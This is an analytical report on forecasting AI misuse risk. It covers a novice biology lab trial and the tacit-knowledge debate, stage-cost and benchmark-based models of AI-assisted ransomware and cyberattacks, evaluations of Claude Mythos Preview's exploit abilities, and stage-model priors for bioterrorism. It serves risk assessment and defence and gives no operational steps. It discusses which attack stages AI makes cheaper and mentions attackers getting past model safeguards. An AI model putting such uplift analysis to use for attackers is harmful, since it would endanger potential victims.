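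The 41% is an upper estimate of this group's success rate at the practical step, because the 31 people with unworkable plans may also have been less skilled with their hands. If all 31 would have failed even with a good plan, the rate would be 12 of 60, or 20%. If they were as skilled as the others, correct advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25. The true rate is probably between 20% and 41%.

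Some of the wrong plans came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and gave poor answers to badly written questions. 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The re-coded figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people with the internet alone planned better. In the original coding, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although the AI group made its first requests sooner.

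Correct advice also has to reach the person doing the lab work. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but in the UK AI Security Institute's own studies, novices who used it more did better. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, because people who are struggling or more determined may ask more questions. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can show what a movement or a healthy sample looks like.

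### How much of the skill can people write down?

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to write down. Before the reanalysis, some commentators took the trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped the novices. Others thought the models weren't good enough. The disagreement is older than the trial, and it matters for forecasting because better models should remove the second obstacle much faster than the first.

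Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions always leave out part of what their writers know. The article's main example is a Soviet weapons plant that received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that designed the weapon. The plant's staff still needed five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of that time.

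On this view, no one person has all the knowledge such a project requires. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it, and some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that AI can't replace either kind by giving more detailed instructions, and that novices can't tell when those instructions are wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also criticises studies that look only at the first stage of a weapons programme, since each later stage needs different skills and can ruin earlier work.

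In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes a similar case from everyday laboratory work. Biologists learn through something like an apprenticeship, failing repeatedly under someone who has done the work for years. A step in a written procedure may have to be done "gently", but how gently depends on the sample, the equipment and even the weather. Olvera also cites a wealthy cult that failed at several stages of an attack despite employing doctors, engineers and microbiologists.

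A reader who had worked in laboratories replied that this was somewhat exaggerated. In their experience, ordinary coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most of the work. The reader also thought the cult was so incompetent that its failure is little evidence of how others would do. Olvera writes that "None of these difficulties is permanent". Automated laboratories could gradually take over the fine judgments, though experts currently have to adjust the laboratories for each new procedure.

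In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for tacit knowledge offers little protection. They point to a lone extremist who taught himself difficult technical work, and say that people can put the main elements of success into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate enough to help a motivated user build a weapon.

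Their test shows what models can explain, but not whether a novice could carry out the steps. The trial tested this more directly, and its result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of their claim. Participants who had newer models without the usual filters were no more likely to finish than people with a search engine. A motivated user might work harder or longer than a paid volunteer, but would lack a ready-made laboratory.

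In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide laboratory skill into levels by how long it takes to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in the right order and recognising common failures each take weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that the highest levels are a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require them.

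The trial supports Jia and colleagues on the lower levels. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that many would call tacit, within eight weeks and without a teacher. The organisers had expected far fewer to succeed, because people usually learn this kind of work from a mentor.

It also supports one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's points. The 27 people who used the wrong inputs had AI, the internet and unlimited attempts, yet never settled on the right combination. An experienced biologist might have noticed the mistake before starting. But if a model's advice is correct, a novice who can't check it will do just as well by following it, at least until something unexpected happens.

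The outcome then depends on judgment, where AI is still uneven. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the criteria. The agents usually interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Even so, an expert is much more likely than a novice to know which hint to give, so experts may gain more from these models.

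The remaining disagreement is mainly about which skills a harmful project would require. If basic skills are enough, the trial's success rates for growing cells are worrying even without AI. If such a project also needs a team that can adapt each stage to the next, we can learn little from the trial, because its participants worked alone and never had to join the stages.

A new trial could show how much of the barrier was bad advice. METR recommends running one about every six months, since four leading models came out during the first trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, but people who can run such a study are harder to find than the money. If 2026 models gave every participant a workable plan and the assembly success rate stayed near 16%, practical skill would be the likely bottleneck. A rise towards 32% would mean that the 2025 novices had been more capable than their results suggested.

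## Which steps limit AI-assisted cyberattacks?

In the laboratory trial, participants could work for days before learning that a step had failed. People who attack computer networks often find out within seconds, can easily try again, and can practise on a copy of the same software. Most of the steps are also digital, so AI can help with nearly all of them. Bottlenecks in cyberattacks should therefore ease sooner than those in physical work, and by 2026 some had eased.

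### Where an attack costs the most

A better model saves attackers the most at the stage that takes most of their time or money. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify that stage for Google DeepMind. They argue that a few expensive stages have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups, and that the main risk from AI is that it could make those stages far cheaper.

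They divided an attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ten of Google's security experts then estimated how much work it would take, without AI, to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total work.

| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
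|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

By Amdahl's law, if AI made weaponization free and nothing else changed, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making reconnaissance free as well would raise that to 2.2 times. Making the four cheapest stages free instead would raise it to only 1.4 times.

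These shares come from famous attacks and assume that a skilled professional does the work. A beginner may be unable to build the tools at any price, so AI could help beginners much more than a 36% saving suggests. The 2020 SolarWinds attack also raises the average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, on 50 tasks matched to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws, where it often failed because it defaulted to generic strategies. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale.

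### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

SaferAI, a research group, has tried to use benchmark scores to estimate how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do, which cost shares don't show. Its first attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one stage of an attack on a large company, developing malware. The researchers told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of success at this stage without AI. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and asked for each task how the chance would change if that task were the hardest the group's AI could solve.

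The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Eleven experts agreed to take part, but only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

Much of the wide range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth task, the remaining experts in one group settled on 55–60% and those in the other on 33%. The first group thought an AI able to solve such a puzzle would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought puzzles are isolated problems, while real attacks involve many connected ones. Testing AI on more puzzles wouldn't resolve this disagreement, so Murray and colleagues recommended tests closer to real attacks.

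In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete attacks, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. Each is a stage model, a series of steps that must all succeed. The expected harm per year is

$$N \times A \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success. The chance of success is

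$$P = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B),$$

where $s_i$ means success at stage $i$ and $B$ is the AI's benchmark score. An attack that fails at any stage is over, so the experts only have to estimate each stage on the assumption that the one before it worked. This also avoids treating the stages as independent. Attackers who get through one difficult stage are probably skilled, and the experts can allow for that when they judge the next.

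The researchers represent these relationships as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. Here, the arrows run from benchmark scores to the chances of success at each stage, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. A user can enter the scores of any real or hypothetical model, and a computer then draws values for all the other quantities many thousands of times. Each draw uses a single expert's estimates, so one person's pessimism about one stage isn't mixed with another's optimism about the next.

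Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment. That one attack required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of security expert.

### The numbers for one kind of attack

Without AI, the small-firm model has 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has a 6.4% chance of technical success, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

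Ransom makes up only about a fifth of the harm. Around 30% of victims pay, averaging $550,000 each, so the average successful attack brings in about $165,000, while the victim spends about $650,000 on recovery. A group of ten people would collect roughly $2.1 million a year before costs. The researchers checked this income estimate against criminals' known incomes and found it plausible.

The study compared two levels of AI. "Current" meant an AI that matched the best scores in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. "Saturated" meant an AI that could do even the hardest tasks the study used from both benchmarks. The table gives the most likely values from the simulated experts, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

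| | Current AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Harm per year | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

Harm nearly doubles between the two levels, but the range for current AI alone spans a factor of about 200. The table's figures aren't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline simply multiplies best guesses together, while the table gives the peaks of very lopsided distributions. Comparing them would make it look as if current AI adds almost nothing and lowers an attacker's chance of success from 6.4% to 1.6%.

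The human experts expected much larger increases in harm for the same attack than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. People who agree about what AI can do at each stage may therefore still disagree widely about harm, because they expect different numbers of criminals to use it.

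Current AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine attacks, most of all in amateur email fraud. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing, so the two falls are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

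Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact figures for decisions. Some of their assumptions probably make the estimated harm too high. They assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, although developers try to block misuse, and that defenders don't respond at all. If only one attacker in five could get past the safeguards, the extra harm from AI would be about a fifth as large. Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The models leave out new kinds of attack, and each covers only one route, although a real attacker who is blocked may find another.

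Some steps are also only weakly linked to the benchmarks. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, partly because some of its puzzles involve encryption. They admit that neither of their two benchmarks fits this step well and that ransom size may have little to do with either.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

About six months after those simulations, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw from working out how to use it in an attack, two skills that news reports often mix up.

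Mythos Preview did jump ahead on the second skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This skill is largely part of weaponization, the stage that Google's experts had found most expensive.

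The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But much of the increase may come from more searching rather than better searching, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. On curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

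Still, Mythos Preview seems to raise fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. People have to check what the AI reports, so if checking is the bottleneck, a model that finds the same flaws with fewer false alarms can be much more useful in practice.

Mythos Preview's results also test the disagreement among SaferAI's first experts. The model essentially saturated Cybench, which is half of what the "saturated" case requires. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, it completed 29.2% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%. The sceptical group was right that puzzle-solving scores overstate models' ability to complete an attack. But Gemini 3 Pro had completed none, so whole attacks were also becoming feasible quickly.

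The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI reports that on one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every time. These networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. Nobody was defending them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, according to the institute's research as quoted in dgavey's Hacker News thread. Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

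The same discussion puts the cost of a complete takeover at around $10,000. An attacker's profit at that cost depends heavily on the defenders. If $10,000 bought a technically successful ransomware attack on a small firm, the expected ransom in SaferAI's baseline would be about 16 times the cost. If it bought only an attempt with the baseline's 6.4% chance of success, the expected ransom would be about $10,600 and the attacker would barely break even.

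### Incidents and losses

If AI has removed an important bottleneck, the number of successful attacks should rise. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A Marsh executive attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI, but also blamed companies for taking longer to contain attacks.

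The difference is too big to be due to chance if the incidents were unrelated. But one flaw in widely used software can affect many companies in the same fortnight, and Marsh may have had more clients by October. The Epoch data that Stewart described as flat cover much of the same period, which is another reason not to treat the doubling as a general trend.

Surveys show that attackers use AI, but not how much it helps them. IBM (2026) found that one in four malicious data breaches involved AI, 56% more than a year earlier. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. In one survey, 84% of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*). In another, two-thirds of victims thought AI had made the attacks more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI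 Boosted Attack Effectiveness*).

Victims rarely see which tools an attacker used, so some of these answers must be guesses. Even an accurate share of attacks involving AI wouldn't measure uplift. If every criminal used AI to write emails they would otherwise have written themselves, AI would be involved in 100% of attacks without causing any of them. The higher cost of breaches that involve AI could also mean that better-organised criminals, who choose richer targets, are more likely to use AI.

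In 2025, the first year the FBI counted complaints involving AI separately, it received 22,364 of them, with reported losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts all reported cybercrime losses that year at $20.877 billion, so complaints involving AI accounted for about 4% of the total. The FBI thinks the true figure could be higher, since many victims can't tell that a message or voice was artificial.

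Most of these losses came from investment scams, in which the victim hands over the money, rather than from breaking into computers. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that these scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. In the wider list from the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, investment fraud cost $8.6 billion and breaches of companies' data cost $435 million. The limiting step in investment scams is persuading people, which hacking benchmarks don't measure. The figures predate Mythos Preview, so they don't reflect any effect of its skills.

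### The limits that remain

Attackers still have to choose a worthwhile target. In SaferAI's models, AI brought in more groups that attack small companies but hardly increased the number that attack large ones. AI can collect information about thousands of firms, but that doesn't give a criminal group the means to deal with a large company's defences.

Whether criminals get paid also depends mostly on other people. The simulated experts put the chance that a victim pays at about 30% without AI, 34% with current AI, and 30% with AI that saturates the benchmarks. Better software for breaking in doesn't make a victim with good backups more willing to pay. This bottleneck limits criminals' income more than harm, because victims must repair their systems whether they pay or not. It doesn't restrain attackers who want to cause damage or steal secrets.

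The risk of detection limits what attackers gain by retrying. With a 29% chance of success per run, three independent runs would produce at least one success about 64% of the time, but only if nobody noticed the earlier failures. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason that harm rose with AI in any of the nine models. The simulated experts cited a greater risk of police attention and a lack of the infrastructure needed to run more attacks.

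Defenders can use the same tools, and Project Glasswing gave some of them a head start. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, reported that in under three weeks leading models did as much security testing as people would do in a year. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Marsh says attackers still get in through longstanding weaknesses such as unpatched software. Epoch AI expects that if skills like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

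These limits all differ from the lack of practical skill that held back the laboratory novices. An attacker can copy a working tool for free and use it against many targets, whereas each person in a laboratory has to learn the work. A low success rate is also less of an obstacle. In SaferAI's baseline, a criminal group fails in about 187 of its 200 attempts each year and still makes a living, because it doesn't matter which 13 firms it gets into. An attacker who needs to break into one well-guarded network can't switch to other targets after failing, and each attempt may alert the defenders.

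## How should a prior about misuse be built from stages and base rates?

Ransomware attacks are so common that an insurance broker can compare one fortnight with another. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a terrorist epidemic by counting, because no terrorist has ever caused one. A forecaster has to build the prior from parts, and should do it in the open so that other people can see which part they disagree with. The usual parts are the number of serious attempts in a year, $N$, the chance that an attempt passes every stage, and the chance that a successful attack does great harm, $H$:

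$$R = N \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \times P(H \mid \text{success}).$$

Here $R$ is the expected number of catastrophes per year, and $s_i$ means success at stage $i$, as in SaferAI's models of cyberattacks. When $R$ is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one catastrophe, $1 - e^{-R}$.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula, with average harm as its last term, to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. They could put rough numbers on cyberattacks but judged the evidence on biological attacks too thin for a firm figure, so any number for biology relies heavily on judgment.

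### What history offers

*To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (Olvera) counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) used a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only the anthrax letters caused deaths.

Other definitions give very different totals. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020.

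| What someone counts | Number | Years | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events involving biological agents | 123 | 31 | 4.0 |
| Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 33 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Fatal attacks | 1 | about 45 | 0.02 |
| Attacks that started an epidemic | 0 | about 45 | 0 |

Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether base rates should include suspected and attempted uses of biological weapons, or even cases where someone would have used one if they could have got it. Most counted only completed events, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons.

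Each count can be useful in the right part of the formula. The broad counts give some information about attempts, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that many recorded incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. A forecaster who puts all 123 events into $N$, then multiplies by the success rate of serious, well-prepared attackers, will get much too high a number.

Public records also miss attempts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the example of one toxin, for which the public record implies about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States. Some experts thought more than 10 people a year intended to use it. If attempts are 30 times as common as they seem but the number of successes is right, each attempt must be 30 times less likely to succeed. Together, these corrections don't change the number of past successes, but they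 matter for forecasts because they imply many more failing attackers whom AI could help.

Attacks also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average over several decades may not describe any single decade well.

The practitioners Olvera interviewed gave several reasons why biological attacks are rare. Biological weapons are hard to make, and they are also poorly suited to most purposes, which deters even people who want to kill. An attacker can't control when or where a disease spreads, and it may reach the attacker's own side. Guns and bombs are cheaper, faster and more predictable.

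There may also be very few people with both the motive and the means. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a version of this idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which the people who know how to make such a weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. AI could increase the overlap by giving people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make one.

Nobody knows how large the first group is. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and the access. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and somewhat more including the private sector. Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70. He started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and assumed that one in ten has a particular skill, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. Multiplying these shares assumes they are independent.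 If everyone with the skill works in a laboratory with the equipment, which is at least plausible, the answer is ten times larger.

Why attacks are rare affects the forecast, because AI would change some of the causes more than others. If attacks are rare because they are difficult, a good enough AI tutor would remove that protection, but it would change much less if they are rare because hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. The historical record fits both explanations.

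### What zero events can tell a forecaster

A simple rule estimates the yearly rate from $k$ events in $T$ years as

$$\frac{k + 0.5}{T}.$$

Adding half an event to the count keeps the estimate above zero when nothing has happened yet. The half comes from the Jeffreys prior, which *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* mentions as an attempt to make the answer independent of how someone expresses the unknown probability. One fatal attack in 45 years gives an estimate of 3.3% a year, and no epidemics in 45 years gives 1.1%.

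The second figure's numerator is just the added half event, since no events were observed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, in effect recommend adding a whole event, which doubles the estimate to 2.2%. Adding a tenth of an event would give 0.2%. They also warn that their rule is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and the practitioners' explanations give such reasons.

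Older versions of the rule also gave different forecasts depending on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Their forecasts differ because choosing different units made them start with different assumptions about earthquakes, before they looked at any data.

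Forty-five years without an epidemic started by terrorists rules out high rates. If terrorists started one every decade on average, the chance of going 45 years without one would be about 1%. But if the true rate were 1% a year, the chance would be 64%, and if it were 0.01% a year, more than 99%. An argument for 0.01% over 1% therefore has to rest on something other than the absence of epidemics.

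One option is to extrapolate from smaller attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a power law in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer, so about one fatal attack in 100 would kill at least 10,000 people. If fatal attacks occur at a rate of 3.3% a year, attacks that large occur at 0.033% a year, some 30 times less than the estimate from zero epidemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, which would raise the figure to 1%. Their assumed attack rate seems too high, since nearly all the incidents they list killed nobody. The power law is also extrapolated from attacks that mostly could not spread from person to person.

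The same rule shows why the formula needs a separate term for harm. If an attack with ten times as many deaths is only three times rarer, larger attacks contribute more to expected deaths than smaller ones, and a prior for attacks of any size is a bad substitute for a prior for a catastrophe.

A forecaster who can't choose between 0.033% and 1.1% should average them rather than pick the lower number for sounding more sober. With equal weights, the average is 0.57%, about half the higher figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the more general point that uncertainty about an extremely low estimate usually means the risk is greater, because the true risk could be much further above the estimate than below it.

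### Multiplying the stages

Stage models let a forecaster use knowledge that a count of zero leaves out. In a hypothetical attack with six stages, an attacker who reaches a stage has a 0.5 chance of passing it at four of the stages and a 0.2 chance at the other two. In this example, AI raises the chance of passing each of the four easier stages to 0.9 but doesn't help with the two hard ones. There are four attempts a year, and one success in ten does great harm.

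| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt passes all six stages | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 1.0% | 10% |
| Chance of great harm in a year | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, the two hard stages keep the total low (here below 4% for each attempt). They don't limit the relative rise, which would be about tenfold whether each hard stage had a 0.2 or a 0.002 chance of success. It can therefore be true both that nearly every attempt will still fail and that AI has made a successful attack ten times as likely.

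Righetti, at the research group GovAI, built a model of this kind for lone attackers and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. The model starts with the number of people who have enough education and money. It then estimates how many could do the laboratory work, how many of those would get past practical obstacles and the police, and how many would try in a given year. The last two terms are the chance that an attack causes at least 10,000 deaths, which Righetti puts at 20%, and the number of deaths if it does.

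In this model, about 89,000 people worldwide have the ability today, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. The laboratory trial found no such gain from mid-2025 AI models. If a later AI model produced that gain and nobody added safeguards, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000, while the yearly chance would rise only sevenfold, to about 1%. The risk grows more slowly because most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti thinks non-specialists are less likely to try.

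### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump would have to do to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. Yudkowsky revisited the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had done the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

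Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts usually go wrong in three ways. Most importantly, people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability for stage five should be that of a candidate who has already won four stages, and who is evidently stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August. Even people who know this find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than being surprised does. People also forget that there may be another way to reach the outcome. Finally, they avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can make any outcome look impossible, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

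The last problem arises in the abstract attack if a forecaster splits one of the 0.5 stages into three parts. Each part then needs a probability of 0.79 to leave the total unchanged. Giving each part a cautious-sounding 0.6 would lower the stage's probability to 0.22, although nothing about the attack has changed. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that readers who have studied overconfidence may be especially vulnerable to this mistake, since the correct probabilities for single stages can sound overconfident.

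Yudkowsky recommends against this style of reasoning altogether and gave as an "egregious" example an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the chances that each step in freezing and later reviving a person would go well. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, as a footnote explained. Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine surprises properly, and that an early version had too many categories for "other" failures, which together came to 75%, but defended the method. Businesses routinely estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the shares who get through each step, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the total. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used stages all the time.

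Kaufman has the stronger argument about the method. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, and one surprising nomination is little evidence that people usually get these probabilities wrong in the same direction. The name "fallacy" is also risky because it lets people dismiss a stage model without saying which stage is wrong. Yudkowsky's list is still useful for checking such a model.

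Avoiding extreme probabilities can even push a misuse estimate up. A middling guess is too low when the true chance at a stage is 0.9, but far too high when it is one in a million. A stage model of terrorism contains both kinds of number, so the direction of the total error isn't obvious. In a survey that Righetti used, some forecasters' estimates of how many people would try to start an epidemic seemed unreasonably high, and Righetti suspected they had misread the question.

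Righetti's estimate for practical obstacles is an example of deliberate conditioning. Several methods suggested that about 20% of ordinary novices would overcome these obstacles. Righetti raised the figure for people who had already managed the laboratory work, because they are probably more capable or determined. How far to raise it is a matter of judgment. The report's text gives 50%, while its tables use 26% or 33%. If people mostly got through the laboratory stage by luck, the increase should be close to zero.

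### When a few attackers are much better than the rest

Differences between attackers can cause a much bigger error than this. Suppose that 95% of attackers have a 0.1 chance at each of six stages and the other 5% have a 0.8 chance. The average chance at each stage is 13.5%. Multiplying that average six times gives 0.0006%. The true chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes all six stages is

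$$0.95 \times 0.1^6 + 0.05 \times 0.8^6 \approx 1.3\%,$$

which is more than 2,000 times higher. The average was right for a group in which everyone attempts every stage, but the weaker attackers drop out early:

| Stage | Share of capable attackers among those who reach it | Chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 64% |
| 4 | 96% | 77% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 80% |
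| 6 | 99.9% | 80% |

The percentages in the last column multiply to 1.3%. They are the conditional probabilities that Yudkowsky asks for, and they rise steeply from one stage to the next even though no attacker gets any better. A forecaster who has only seen people fail at the first stage would have no direct evidence of this rise.

Who benefits from AI then matters more than the average benefit. If AI tripled the weaker attackers' chance of success at every stage, from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance would rise only from 1.31% to 1.38%. Raising the capable attackers' chance at every stage from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the original 1.31%. The weaker attackers become important if AI makes them fairly good at every stage. At 0.5 per stage, they would contribute slightly more to the overall chance than the capable attackers do now.

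Trials with novices can therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate the risk of misuse. A large gain on each task may add almost nothing to the total risk, and a trial that finds no gain among novices doesn't show whether AI is helping people who already had most of the skills.

Righetti estimates separate rates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else, rather than using one average. The second group is over 100 times as large as the first, but Righetti thinks the biology specialists are about 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. If each group's rate of trying applies to all its members, the central estimates imply that specialists make less than 2% of all attempts but about three-quarters of the attempts that get past the laboratory and practical stages.

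People also differ in how long they would keep trying. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in at least a month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Given forecasters' estimates of success after different amounts of effort, people willing to spend at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes among science and engineering graduates. If AI shortened the work to three months, many people who now give up would persist long enough to finish it.

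### Other routes and more attempts

A plain product assumes that every listed stage is necessary. Where an attacker has two independent ways to pass a stage, with chances $p_1$ and $p_2$, Anterola and colleagues replace that stage's probability with

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

In the abstract attack, adding a second route with a 0.2 chance of success to each hard stage would raise that stage's probability from 0.2 to 0.36, and the total from 0.25% to 0.81%. The gain would be smaller if an attacker who fails by one route usually lacks what the other requires. Entire attacks can also follow different routes, and a forecaster has to add up the risk from each. Righetti's model covers one such route and leaves out states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests treating its result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

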